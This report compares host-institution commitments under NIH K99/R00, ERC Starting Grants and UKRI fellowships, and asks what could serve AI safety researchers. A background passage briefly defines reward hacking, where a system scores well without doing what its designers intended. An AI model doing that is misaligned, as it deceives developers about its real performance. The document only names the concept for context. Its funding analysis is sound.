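# Host-institution commitments in research independence fellowships, and what could replace them for AI safety researchers

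## What does a host institution add to a fellowship?

An independence fellowship is a competitive award meant to turn a trained researcher into the leader of their own research programme. Governments and charities run many of them, mostly in the sciences. The funder usually requires a host institution, normally a university, to employ or house the award holder and take legal responsibility for the grant. The funder also expects the host to contribute something of its own, such as a lasting job or the cost of a first laboratory.

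The arrangement is harder to copy in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Some of its researchers work in universities, but many others work in nonprofits, in AI companies or alone on a grant. For them, the organisation that would sign the host's letter may be two years old or may not exist.

### From doctorate to research group

A research career in the sciences usually starts with a doctorate, spent working for several years on one project under a supervisor. People who stay in research then tend to take one or more fixed-term postdoctoral jobs in an established scientist's group. That scientist's grants pay for the job, and their interests largely determine the topic.

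The next step, becoming a principal investigator (PI), is a different sort of work. A PI leads a funded project and answers for its science, which means choosing the questions, hiring people and finding the money to keep them. In the United States, the usual way in is the tenure track, a university post that leads to a permanent one after a review some years in. The nearest British equivalent is an open-ended post, which has no fixed end date.

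The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, built its Pathway to Independence Award around this step. The award has two phases: up to two years of further supervised work (the K99), then up to three years of independent funding (the R00), which starts only when the researcher has a tenure-track job or its equivalent. (NIH plans to replace the K99 with a similar transition award for applications due from October 2027.)

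Only people who are not yet independent may apply, so NIH lists signs of independence: a full-time faculty position, a start-up package (the money, equipment and staff a university gives new faculty to begin a research group), research space of one's own, the right to supervise graduate students or hire staff, and the right to apply for NIH research grants as principal investigator. Someone who works entirely on another investigator's grants, in that investigator's space, probably still counts as a trainee. NIH warns that citing an item or two does not settle a case. Institutions grant every item on the list, and none concerns the quality or originality of the person's science.

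The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of investigator-led research, looks at publications instead. Applicants for its Starting Grant, worth up to €1.5 million over five years, can show potential for independence by, for example, having produced one important paper as main author or without their doctoral supervisor (ERC, 2026). A postdoc can do this through research alone, but needs a department's decision to acquire the signs of independence that NIH looks for.

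### Seven kinds of support

NIH's signs, together with the commitment letter that the ERC requires from every host, cover seven kinds of support:

1. A post and salary: a university appoints the fellow as an assistant professor.
2. Start-up money: a department gives the fellow a sum to buy supplies before the first outside grant arrives.
3. Space and equipment: the fellow gets a laboratory, and the host pays to refit it.
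4. Staff: the fellow may hire a technician and take on doctoral students.
5. Administration: a finance office keeps the accounts and sends the fellow clear figures on time.
6. Control over the research: the fellow decides how to spend the grant and whom to invite as a co-author.
7. Standing to apply for further grants: the host lets the fellow submit bids as PI.

The kinds overlap in practice, and a start-up package often covers several of them. The seventh is easy to overlook because it costs the host little. But many large funders make their grants to institutions, so a researcher cannot compete for that money unless an eligible institution puts them forward.

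### Why a salary is not enough

A rich enough funder could replace most of what a host provides by paying the researcher directly. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American biomedical charity, comes close to this. It employs its Investigators on renewable seven-year terms, with full salary, benefits and a research budget. Investigators still keep their academic appointments and laboratories at a host university, and HHMI pays the university occupancy fees for the space. Their example shows what a host still provides when money is no longer the problem, but they are established scientists, so it is a poor guide to what a beginner needs.

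HHMI is also selective about host institutions. *Laboratory Head Transfers*, its policy for scientists who want to change universities, requires a dean or similar official to confirm an unconditional tenure-track appointment in writing before a move can go ahead. The offer letter must describe the laboratory space, commit the university to paying for any renovation, set out its support for the research, and list teaching and other duties. The university then signs a collaboration agreement. For-profit companies are not eligible, nor are institutes whose policies on intellectual property or open publication conflict with HHMI's.

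One plausible reason for funders to seek a host commitment is that it can outlast the award. When an HHMI Investigator fails a scientific review, HHMI's support normally continues for two years and then stops, but the university appointment may continue. A new group leader on a fellowship of three to five years is far more exposed, because without a post that outlasts the award, they would be looking for their next job at about the time their first results came in.

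A host also provides things that are hard for an individual to buy. An individual cannot enrol doctoral students, for example, because they have to enrol at a university. Funders also want a legal entity that can hold money, keep accounts and answer for misconduct, so the ERC makes its grant to the host, which must first sign a separate agreement with the researcher. The host does not always have to employ the researcher, since the ERC can accommodate a PI who is self-employed, or whose employer cannot act as host, if it approves the terms. A legal entity must still be responsible for the grant.

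Fellowships are often smaller than they look. The R00 pays at most $249,000 a year, including indirect costs, which cover the host's overheads such as buildings and administration. Indirect cost rates vary a good deal, but if they are 50 per cent of direct costs, $166,000 is left for the researcher's salary and benefits, any staff and all the supplies. That might support a professor and one assistant, but it will not equip a laboratory, so the award works as intended only if the host adds its own money.

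### Promises to employ, to spend and not to interfere

Funders want different things from a host, and some care most about the host employing the fellow. For its Future Leaders Fellowships, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's national research funder, asks an academic host to confirm an open-ended independent post in the UK, or a route to one, that the fellow can take up by the end of the award (UKRI, 2026). The host also commits to paying a share of the fellow's salary from the third year.

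NIH also requires a job offer, but its R00 rules commit the host to much more spending. The university must offer the salary and start-up package that it would give a new hire without a grant, and it may not use the award to make up for a smaller offer. NIH also requires protected research time, a share of working hours that the host guarantees will not go to teaching or other duties. For most R00 holders the minimum is 75 per cent. The host therefore has to pay someone else to teach the courses, and it has to leave the researcher alone during the protected hours.

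The ERC emphasizes that last idea. Its hosts must engage the researcher for the length of the project and provide facilities and administrative help. In the commitment letter, they also guarantee the researcher's independence in using the budget, publishing as senior author, choosing and supervising the team, writing the scientific reports and applying for other funding. They accept portability, the award holder's right to move the grant to another host, as long as the project's objectives remain achievable. The letter does not require a job afterwards or a start-up package.

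Some of these promises are easier to check than others. A funder can confirm that an employment contract exists, but to judge a host's spending it has to estimate what the host would have given without the fellowship. A university can cut its usual start-up package by the value of the fellowship and still, on paper, have provided one. This is substitution, in which the fellowship pays for what the host would have paid for anyway. To guard against it, NIH compares the package with those of other recent hires, and it can refuse to start the R00 if the commitment looks inadequate.

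A host can easily sign a promise not to interfere, then break it in ways too small for a funder to notice, such as when a head of department pressures a fellow over a hiring decision. Portable funding is probably the best protection against this, because a researcher who can take the money elsewhere has some bargaining power without having to prove that anyone broke a rule.

### What AI safety researchers do, and where

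*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could be catastrophic for humanity. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into a technical agenda of five problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

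AI safety research has grown into several lines of work. Alignment research tries to make an AI system's objectives match the ones its developers intend. Control research looks for ways to constrain harmful behaviour in case that fails. Interpretability research examines a model's internal mechanisms to find out how it produces its answers.

AI safety research is done at universities, in groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers have no employer and are funded by grants. Because many project leaders are not professors, "research lead" is a more useful term here than PI for someone who sets a research agenda and directs others' work, whether or not they hold a university post.

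Only the third of the seven kinds of support changes much for these people. Where a biologist needs a bench and a freezer, most alignment researchers need compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) and model access (permission to study a model, ranging from ordinary use to inspecting its internal workings). Theorists may need neither. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate research areas in AI reliability and security, and recommended subsidised access to the most advanced models as one way to help the field.

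Their respondents also rated eight areas as highly important but unlikely to progress much with $10 million over two years, including some that depend on a deep understanding of how models work internally. The ratings are only suggestive, because a handful of people rated each area. But $10 million is several times an ERC Starting Grant, so if the respondents are right, a new lead in such an area would depend heavily on what the host could add.

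A host institution cannot promise model access as freely as it can promise laboratory space. A university owns its laboratories, and it can buy or rent compute if it has the money. Its researchers can also download models whose developers publish them. But the most advanced models belong to the companies that built them, and a host can promise deep access to those only if the company agrees.

### The shortage of research leads

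The case for bringing independence fellowships into AI safety rests on the claim that the field has plenty of newcomers but too few researchers able to direct them. The best recent evidence comes from MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship in AI safety. In the last quarter of 2025, its staff interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that a major bottleneck for technical organisations was the scarcity of senior people who can supervise. Each supervisor can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, so an organisation with money to hire may still be unable to grow.

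The organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision. This presumably worsens the shortage, since fewer juniors get the experience that would make them senior. Three-month fellowships do not solve this, and some interviewees found them too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close guidance.

This is weak evidence. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also chose whom to interview, and it raises money to train researchers. O'Brien and colleagues also name a shortage of skilled researchers as a bottleneck, along with inadequate funding and uncertainty about priorities, but they mention it as background to their survey and did not measure it.

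*AI safety undervalues founders*, an online essay, claims that the field is not short of ideas worth leading, and names control, scalable oversight and interpretability among the agendas that could absorb more people. This is an advocate's assertion, but if it is right, the field is more likely to lack leaders than topics.

A host's promise of a post would solve nearly all of the problem if capable people lack positions from which to lead, but would do little by itself if few people have the judgement to run an agenda, because they would need longer apprenticeships. The interviews point mostly to a shortage of judgement. They describe research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects without constant guidance, as perhaps the hardest skill to develop. There is also some sign of a shortage of positions, since a few of the larger, established organisations had the capacity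 to take on more people but were limited by headcount.

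## What must a university promise before an R00 award starts?

The K99/R00 addresses both of these shortages, judgement and positions, in medical research. The K99 pays for more apprenticeship, and the R00 then pays for independent work in a post the researcher has to find during the K99. A panel of scientists reviews the whole plan once, at the start. After that, the R00 depends mostly on the job offer, and NIH staff decide whether it is good enough.

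### Two years to find a post

The current terms are in NIH announcement PA-24-194. NIH accepts applications from people in supervised postdoctoral jobs who have no more than four years of postdoctoral research experience. To start the R00, they must have accepted a full-time post as a tenure-track assistant professor, or an equivalent, by the end of the K99. The hiring university then applies on their behalf at least two months before the R00 begins. It sends an updated research plan, a detailed budget and a letter from the head of department stating what the university will provide.

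A researcher who finds no post in time loses the R00. NIH's *12.2.3 Career Transition Awards*, a chapter of its general grants policy, allows up to one extra year with no extra money, if NIH approves. But NIH's separate institutes run the awards, and some are stricter. Under *Transition to the Independent (R00) Phase*, from the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), staff will wait for the result of an interview that the researcher scheduled before the K99 ended, but not for one arranged later. A researcher can therefore lose an award won two years earlier because of a slow hiring season or a hiring freeze.

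### Independence at the right moment

Signs of independence that NIH counts against a K99 applicant, such as a start-up package and the power to hire, are more or less what the hiring university has to provide before the R00 can start.

NIH gives neither the K99 nor the R00 to someone who takes a faculty job, or any research job without a mentor, before the K99 is issued. At the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a K99 holder who applies for an independent NIH grant counts as independent from then on and loses both awards, according to NIH's table of each institute's rules. NIH also excludes anyone who has ever held an independent faculty post or its equivalent "in academia, industry or elsewhere". This rule would probably exclude someone who has led a research team at a nonprofit or a company, even if no university had ever employed them.

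The opposite risk is that a university gives a postdoc a new title but leaves them working in their old supervisor's laboratory. NIH encourages researchers to move elsewhere for the R00 but does not require it. It asks for a plan for separating from the mentor, and stresses this most for people who stay. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) wants that plan as a letter signed by the researcher and the mentor. The letter should also cover whether the researcher will still have access to materials from the mentor's laboratory, since a new group cannot work independently if it cannot get its reagents or animal strains.

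### Time for research

The minimum of 75 per cent protected research time, or 50 per cent for surgeons, applies throughout the R00. Without it, a department could hire someone for their grant and then give them a full teaching load, so that NIH in effect paid for the teaching. Some of the protected time can go to research outside the R00 project, so the researcher can start work that will support the next grant application.

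A university can easily promise in a letter that a researcher will have 75 per cent of their time for research, so some institutes ask how it will free that time. The National Library of Medicine's *Application Instructions for R00 Transition Applications* require the letter to describe what the university will do, such as cutting the researcher's teaching or committee work. If the university cuts their teaching, the letter must explain who will take it on.

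NINDS (2019) went further in guidance for clinicians on its other career awards. It counts half a day a week as 10 per cent of a person's time, excludes research done at night and on weekends, and does not accept a bare statement that the candidate will have 75 per cent protected time. By that count, 75 per cent protected time leaves a day and a quarter each week for teaching, committees and everything else. The guidance does not govern the R00, but a K99 holder could apply the same test to a job offer.

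### Money the grant may not replace

According to the announcement, the award requires no cost sharing, the formal term for a host's contribution to the cost of a funded project. In practice, though, the R00 conditions commit the host to spending a good deal on the researcher rather than on the project's budget.

The ban on substitution keeps departments from using an R00 to replace their own start-up funding. Suppose a department normally gives a new assistant professor $800,000 to set up a laboratory, but offers $300,000 to a candidate who has an R00 worth $747,000 over three years. The candidate still ends up with more than any of their colleagues and may not feel cheated, but the department has saved $500,000 at NIH's expense.

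Salary is harder to police, because many American medical schools pay only part of a professor's salary and expect the professor to raise the rest from grants, a practice known as salary recovery. If other new professors have to do this, an R00 holder who charges some salary to the grant is not subsidising the university any more than they are. NLM allows the charge if the university pays the share of base salary that it routinely pays new faculty. NINDS caps the share of the holder's salary that can come from the R00 at 30 per cent. NCI mentions that some holders spend 75 per cent of their time on the R00 and take no salary from it, which leaves more of the grant for research.

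The institutes also differ in how much proof they require. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) *R00 Application Submission Instructions* require the department head to state the start-up package in dollars, list any restrictions on spending it, and certify that it is comparable to those of other recent hires. The restrictions are worth asking about, because money that expires after two years or can only buy equipment is worth less than the stated amount. NCI asks for a written assurance that the R00 will not offset the usual package or salary, and a copy of the signed job offer.

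Comparability is a relative test, so a department that gives all its new hires very little can pass it. NIH can partly guard against this by rejecting a commitment as inadequate, and it expects an R00 host to have suitable infrastructure and a history of winning outside research money. But the comparison relies largely on what the department reports about its own past offers, and the announcement says only that NIH staff "may" review the package.

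### A job that does not depend on the grant

NIH will not release the R00 until the researcher has a job, while a cautious university would prefer to be sure of the NIH money before creating the job. NIH therefore requires the university to commit first, by confirming that the appointment is not contingent on the award. NLM applies the same condition to the continuation of salary. Otherwise a university could offer an assistant professorship that was in effect a three-year contract at NIH's expense, and withdraw it if the award never arrived.

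This condition also affects who loses if NIH refuses to activate the award. The researcher keeps the job but loses up to $747,000 in research money. The university loses the grant's overheads but keeps the new professor on the terms it offered. So the penalty for a stingy package falls mainly on the researcher, who has already accepted it by then.

NINDS urges K99 holders to contact the institute before they start interviewing, because an unsuitable post or package will block the award. NIH suggests that the researcher or the university discuss the commitment with NIH staff before settling the offer. Early contact also helps the candidate negotiate, since being able to tell a dean that NIH will reject a package gives them real leverage before they sign but very little afterwards.

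A non-contingent appointment still does not guarantee full pay after the R00 ends. NIH expects R00 holders to win an R01, its standard grant for an independent research project, during the R00 phase, and the host must explain how it will help them compete for one. Some will fail, and universities that rely on salary recovery may cut the pay of professors without grants. NINDS therefore requires hosts that expect salary recovery to give an explicit plan for years four to six, the three years after a full-length R00, in case the researcher does not bring in enough grant money. Those years are often the last before a tenure decision.

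NINDS does not say what the plan must contain. A promise to make up the missing salary would clearly be enough. It is less clear whether the university could require more teaching in return, which would protect the researcher's income at the expense of their research.

### What $249,000 a year buys

The R00's $249,000 a year includes the host's indirect costs, at a rate that American institutions negotiate with the federal government. At a rate of 60 per cent, the host receives 60 cents for every dollar the researcher spends, which leaves the researcher about $155,600 a year ($249,000 divided by 1.6). This is a simplification, because the rate does not apply to some spending, such as large equipment purchases.

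| Indirect cost rate | Left for the research each year | Paid to the host each year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $216,500 | $32,500 |
| 50% | $166,000 | $83,000 |
| 60% | $155,600 | $93,400 |

If a new professor earns $120,000 and benefits add 30 per cent to any salary, the NINDS ceiling lets the R00 pay $36,000 of the professor's salary, or $46,800 with benefits. A postdoc on $75,000, the most that many institutes pay a K99 holder, costs $97,500 with benefits. That leaves about $11,300 of the $155,600 a year for supplies, equipment, publication fees and travel, or about $58,100 if the professor takes no salary from the grant.

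Neither sum would pay for a second postdoc or a microscope costing several hundred thousand dollars. A biologist needs start-up money for those early, because an R01 application is much stronger when it includes results from the new laboratory. A theorist with no equipment to buy could do far more with the same grant.

### The dispute over indirect costs

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay indirect costs at a flat 15 per cent on all its grants. Massachusetts and other states sued. Oregon Department of Justice's *NIH Indirect Costs*, a timeline of the case, records that a federal court blocked the policy that March and that the First Circuit appeals court upheld the lower court's ruling in January 2026. Ropes & Gray's legal summary, *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision* (2026), explains that the cap violated federal regulations and a condition that Congress had attached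 to NIH's funding.

The government then had 90 days to take the case to the Supreme Court. It did not, and gave no public reason, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations. Negotiated rates therefore still apply to the R00. The Defense Department lost a similar lawsuit over its own cap. Thomas and Scarcella (2026), in *US must pay university group's legal fees*, reported that a judge had ordered the government to pay more than $450,000 towards the legal costs of the Association of American Universities, one of the groups that sued.

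Because the R00 limits total costs, the 15 per cent cap on overheads would have moved money from the host to the researcher, who would have gained about $60,900 a year compared with a 60 per cent rate. But the university would also have lost overheads on all its other NIH grants, probably leaving less money for start-up packages. A K99 holder looking for a job that year might well have had a larger grant but fewer or poorer offers.

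In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for federal grants across the government that could make awards less secure. The proposal does not cap indirect costs, according to *OMB Proposes Sweeping Changes to Federal Grants* (2026) from AACOM, the association of American osteopathic medical colleges. Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, another law firm's summary, adds that agencies could end or suspend an award on grounds of "national interest", and that recipients would have little procedural protection.

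Congress has barred OMB from finalising its proposed grants rule until 11 December 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule. Knott (2026), in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, also put the earliest date for a final rule in mid-December. If the rule takes effect, the ban on contingent appointments will matter more, because NIH could end an R00 partway through, leaving the researcher to rely on the university's promise of a job.

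### Nonprofits and companies as hosts

Besides universities, NIH accepts nonprofits and companies as R00 hosts, but only if it is satisfied with the nature of the post, the researcher's freedom to do independent research and their right to apply for an R01 or similar grant. NIH advises K99 holders to discuss any company offer with NIH staff well before accepting. Foreign institutions cannot host the award. NIH's own laboratories can host the K99 but not the R00, because NIH pays its in-house scientists from a separate budget.

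If a host offers a position other than a tenure-track assistant professorship, NCI asks it to justify calling that position equivalent. A large independent research institute with its own faculty could probably do this easily. A nonprofit founded last year would struggle, because it has no history of outside research funding and no recent hires with whom NIH could compare the offer. For a company, the harder condition to meet is probably the researcher's independence, because companies usually decide what their staff work on and may not want them to apply for public grants.

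Some institutes may be less open to companies than the announcement suggests. NLM's *FAQ Pages* state that someone at an internet company cannot apply for a K99. The K99 is only the first phase of the award, but a company hoping to host an R00 holder from NLM should ask the institute first.

### The KT1/R00 from October 2027

NIH (2026) is merging the K99 with the K22, a smaller scheme for the same career stage, into a new award called the KT1/R00. The change applies to applications due on or after 12 October 2027. The old announcements will expire by 13 July 2027, the date NIH expects to publish the new one in full.

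So far NIH has published a short forecast of the new award, *Mentored Career Transition Award (KT1/R00)* (2026). Both phases keep their present lengths, and the second still requires an approved tenure-track or equivalent post. The forecast describes these posts as "research-intensive", which suggests that protected time will survive in some form. NIH has also said that the award will emphasise dedicated research time and that reviewers will score institutional commitment as part of the applicant's environment and mentorship.

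The forecast does not mention start-up packages, substitution or contingent appointments, and it gives no maximum award. This is only weak evidence that NIH will drop the conditions, since a forecast this short would omit such details anyway, and NIH describes the new award as building on the K99 and K22. But nobody can yet rely on these conditions for the KT1/R00. People who win a K99 under PA-24-194 will presumably keep its terms, and the first KT1 awards should start in July 2028. If the first phase lasts at least a year, no university will have to meet the new R00 conditions before the middle of 2029.

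## What does a host promise under a European Research Council grant?

An ERC host makes its promises before the competition, whereas an R00 host makes them to someone who has already won the award. Applicants for the 2027 Starting Grants had to submit a signed letter from their host by 14 October 2026, and the ERC does not expect to sign the grant agreements until December 2027. Most of these letters will never take effect, because few applicants win a grant. *ERC Starting Grants 2026 Statistics* (2026) lists 4,807 applications and 421 grants for the previous round, a success rate of 8.8 per cent.

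The host cannot choose which promises to make, because the ERC supplies the text of the host's letter and treats every item in it as mandatory. The institution's legal representative must sign, so support from a head of department is not enough. The ERC may reject an application without the letter.

### What the host signs

The promise to engage the PI for the whole project normally means a job with leave, social insurance and pension rights. The PI does not have to work at the host when applying, according to the ERC's *Webinar on ERC Work Programme 2026* (2025), so a postdoc in Boston can apply through a university in Vienna and move only if the grant is awarded. UKRO, the office that advises British universities on EU funding, says in its *Further Clarification* that a PI can also work at the host on secondment from another employer, which must then also sign the agreement between host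 and PI.

The promises about control cover the budget, authorship, the team, scientific reports and other funding. They restrict what a department can do to someone it employs. For example, the host promises that the PI will invite as co-authors the people who contributed substantially, which gives a new group leader grounds to refuse a professor who expects a courtesy authorship.

These rights have limits. The PI picks the postdoc but must follow the host's usual management practices, so the university's pay scales and hiring rules still apply. The host normally owns the results, according to the European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2026), the official commentary on EU grant contracts. The PI can use, for free, any results and existing know-how the project needs.

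The host also promises "appropriate" space and facilities, the equipment and services that the research needs, and help with reports, accounts and logistics. The letter does not quantify any of this, so a PI might struggle to prove that a cramped laboratory was not appropriate. The duty to provide timely and clear financial information matters because a PI who cannot find out how much money is left does not really control the budget.

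### How the letter becomes a contract

In the letter, the host confirms that it intends to sign a supplementary agreement with the PI. This contract must be in place before the host signs its own grant agreement with the ERC's executive agency.

The PI is not a party to the grant agreement, so the supplementary agreement gives them their own claim against the host. The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the model contract for these grants, requires the supplementary agreement to oblige the host to meet its obligations under the grant agreement. The grant agreement repeats the promises in the letter almost word for word, so a host that breaks one of them also breaks its contract with the PI.

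The ERC's template, the *HE ERC Supplementary Agreement* (2022), sets out the minimum rights and duties, though hosts do not have to use it. Any clause that contradicts the grant agreement is void, so a university cannot use the supplementary agreement to take back control of hiring or the budget. The host and the PI can add compatible terms, so the PI can ask for things the letter leaves out, such as a cap on teaching.

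If a department moves a PI's group out of its laboratory halfway through the project and offers nothing comparable, the PI could sue. Under the template, disputes go to national courts, usually in the host's country. But the PI would be suing their employer over the meaning of "appropriate", and the case could outlast the grant.

The PI could also complain to the ERC. The ERC's *Guide for ERC Grant Holders* (2012), written for an earlier EU programme, described the PI as the agency's main contact even though the host was the legal beneficiary, so a PI would not have to go through the host's grants office. The ERC can reduce, suspend or end a grant when, for example, a PI spends too little time on the project, but a similar penalty for a host's failings would hurt the research the PI was trying to protect. The threat of a penalty may still influence a university that wants to host more ERC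 grants.

### Moving the grant

The remaining option is to leave and take the grant to a new host. The PI proposes the transfer to the current host in writing and includes a statement of the results so far. The new host has to be eligible, and the ERC has to approve the change. The current host may object only if national law makes the transfer impossible, not because it would lose overheads or prestige.

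When a PI moves, the old host must also agree a plan for transferring the intellectual property and, if the ERC asks, pass on any advance payment not yet accounted for. It must release equipment that it bought and used only for the project, in return for the part of the cost not yet written off. If it paid €100,000 for a machine and writes it off evenly over five years, the machine would cost €60,000 to take away after two years.

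The transfer rules do not oblige the new host to employ the PI's postdocs and doctoral students, who may not want to move country anyway. A few grants can move only within one EU member state, because the ERC funds them from money that state has transferred to the programme.

Nobody seems to publish how often ERC grants move between hosts. A 2012 report on portability by a working group of SGHRM, an EU steering group on researchers' careers and mobility, found no concrete figures for how many researchers were directly affected. The statistics for the 2026 Starting Grants list winners by the host they applied with, with a note that the host may have changed "in a very few cases". But the ERC published them soon after choosing the winners, so they don't cover moves later in a project.

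The best figures on grant winners moving come from an unusual case, the UK after Brexit. A trade dispute delayed the country's entry to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, so British universities could not host new ERC grants. Winners there had to move to an eligible country or give up the grant. Research Professional News' *Only 20 of around 150 recent UK-based winners of ERC grants committed* to staying reported that the ERC had approved three moves and was processing 15 more. The outlet's later article *Top destinations approved so far are France, Italy, Ireland, Spain, the Netherlands* put the number moving at 22.

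That is about one in seven. The British government had promised to replace the lost money, which made staying much easier, so the figure is weak evidence of how many PIs would leave a bad host. It does suggest that a right to move is worth less to people with homes, families and teams in one place.

### No faculty post

A university keeps its promise under an ERC grant even if it lets the researcher's contract end on the same day as the grant. Some universities may well offer a permanent faculty position to attract or keep a winner, but that is their own decision.

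The letter comes closest to promising job security when it refers to the European Charter for Researchers, a set of principles for employers that includes "stability and permanence of employment". But the European Commission describes the duty to follow the Charter as one of best effort. A host must take specific steps where its practices conflict with the principles, but the duty does not entitle any particular PI to a permanent job.

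The letter also does not limit teaching, except through the PI's time commitment. A Starting Grant holder must spend at least half their working time on the project, so the host can fill the rest with lectures and committees. The minimum for most R00 holders is 75 per cent. UKRO adds that the ERC counts the share over the whole project, so a heavy teaching year is acceptable if a lighter one makes up for it. For a Starting Grant holder on a 70 per cent contract, the minimum is 35 per cent of a full-time post.

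Under the supplementary agreement, the PI also promises to meet the time commitment. A department that assigns too much teaching can therefore put the PI in breach, so it would be sensible for the PI to agree a teaching load before signing.

### Who pays to set up the group

NIH expects the university to pay for a new laboratory. The ERC requires no start-up package, but it lets applicants request extra money on top of the main grant. These are the ceilings for 2027, where "Europe" means the EU and the countries associated with its research programme:

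| Grant | Years since doctorate | Main grant | Extra if already in Europe | Extra if moving to Europe | Minimum time on project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Up to 10 | €1.5m | €1m | €2m | 50% |
| Consolidator | 5 to 15 | €2m | €1m | €2m | 40% |
| Advanced | Any | €2.5m | €1m | €2m | 30% |
| ERC Plus | Any | €7m | None | None | 30% |

In its 2026 programme, the ERC doubled the extra money available to people moving to Europe. To ask for more than €1 million, applicants must live outside Europe at the deadline and justify the amount. The webinar listed start-up costs, major equipment and access to large facilities as possible reasons, and warned that the panel can approve all, some or none of the request. UKRO's *Clarification on ERC Additional Funding* notes that only costs incurred after the project starts are eligible, so the money cannot pay for a laboratory that has to be ready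 on the first day.

In one round of Advanced Grants, which fund established scientists, seven of the 13 winners from outside Europe asked for extra money to set up a new laboratory and team, according to Times Higher Education's *Sharp rise in ERC advanced grant applications from outside Europe*.

Even without the extra funding, a Starting Grant provides more research money than an R00. According to the ERC's *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026), the ERC reimburses direct costs in full and adds 25 per cent of that amount for overheads. A full €1.5 million grant therefore includes about €1.2 million for research, or €240,000 a year for five years, and €300,000 for the host.

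The host may still have to pay for part of the equipment, because the grant normally covers only the value the equipment loses during the project. If a university buys a €400,000 microscope and writes it off over ten years, a five-year grant pays for half. The ERC can make an exception and cover the full price, but the applicant has to ask for this in the proposal.

The letter has no equivalent of NIH's ban on substitution, so a university could give an ERC winner less start-up money than their colleagues without breaking the letter's terms.

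### A gate before the competition

The host can also veto an application, since nobody can compete for a grant without the letter. The ERC's panels judge applications on scientific excellence alone, but a university can refuse to provide the letter for other reasons, including cost.

The faculty of social and political sciences at the University of Lausanne (UNIL) in Switzerland has a formal procedure for candidates seeking a host institute. UNIL's *ERC Starting Grants 2027* (2026), a notice dated 23 July, the day after the call opened, gave candidates until 5 August to submit a file to the institute they hoped to join. The file had to contain a project outline of up to 950 words, a CV, the planned staff and a short case for basing the project there. Candidates also had to estimate needs such as workspace and special equipment, which the institute would have to fund itself.

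By 25 August, each institute either forwarded the candidate's file with its reasons for supporting it or turned the candidate down. The dean's office then assessed the remaining files and sent its choices to the university's grants adviser by 16 September. The adviser checked eligibility and budgets before the vice-rector for research signed the letters.

This procedure probably favours insiders. A postdoc already in the institute can discuss an idea with its director months ahead, while an outsider who first hears of the procedure when the notice appears has less than two weeks. Someone refused in late August still has seven weeks to find another host, but other universities with similar calendars may have closed their lists by then.

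Screening is reasonable from the university's side too, because it has to house a funded group for up to five years, partly at its own expense. Early screening can also help weak applicants, because the ERC bars anyone who scored a B or C at the first stage of the 2026 Starting Grants from applying in 2027. One faculty's rules cannot show how common such screening is, and some hosts may sign for almost anyone eligible.

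### Who the terms suit

These terms look best for a researcher who already has a permanent post and does not need a job from the grant. That researcher gets a large budget, protection from interference and a credible threat to leave. For a researcher without a post, the threat weakens over time. If they spend a Starting Grant evenly, they can take €1.5 million elsewhere at the start but only €300,000 after four years, when they need their next job.

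But a permanent post is expensive to promise, and a university that would never create one for an untested postdoc might sign an ERC letter. Companies and nonprofits can sign too, because the ERC accepts any type of legal entity in Europe with stable and sufficient resources. Research organisations, public or private, must also have a gender equality plan. Requiring permanent posts would exclude many of these hosts and some of their candidates.

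The ERC's terms therefore make it easier for someone without a post to get started, but leave them with little security when the grant ends. This comparison is inferred from the contracts rather than from evidence about careers, and a winner may be able to negotiate more than the minimum. The best time to bargain is before signing the supplementary agreement, when the whole grant is unspent and another university could still host it.

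## Which funders demand a permanent post, and do hosts keep their promises?

An ERC winner without a permanent post has to look for one just as the grant runs out. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) tries to avoid this in its Future Leaders Fellowships, which are open to every discipline, by asking a university to commit to a job before the fellow starts work. The fellowship lasts four years, and the fellow can apply for three more. UKRI sets no upper limit on a university fellow's budget. Past awards have ranged from £300,000 to over £2 million, according to UKRI's *Future Leaders Fellowships*, the call for the scheme's 11th round, which closed to university applicants in June 2026.

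### A post, or a route to one

UKRI's summary of the scheme says that a university must commit to an open-ended independent post during or after the fellowship. The call adds that the post should fit the university's employment policies and practices. UKRI's *Round 11 Guidance for Academic-hosted Applicants* (2025) also accepts a route to such a post.

Promising a route to a permanent post leaves a university much more discretion than promising the post itself. It could, for example, put the fellow on a fixed-term contract with a review in the sixth year and set the standard for passing. Universities have a fair reason to want this, since few would guarantee a permanent job to someone whose independent work they have not yet seen. The American tenure track depends on a review too. But the university that judges the fellow has to pay for the post if the fellow passes. UKRI also expects hosts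 to review each fellow's progress every year, and a fellow can fail to progress at any of these reviews.

UKRI says it cannot help fellows and hosts negotiate an employment contract, and tells fellows to reach agreement before they accept. A careful fellow would ask for written confirmation of the date of any review and the criteria for passing it.

UKRI may stop awarding fellowships to a host that does not give the expected support, or whose fellows stay in academia but do not move into open-ended posts, unless the host has an acceptable justification. UKRI does not specify what would count as acceptable. A university in financial trouble might well argue that it could not afford the post.

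### How the salary moves to the university

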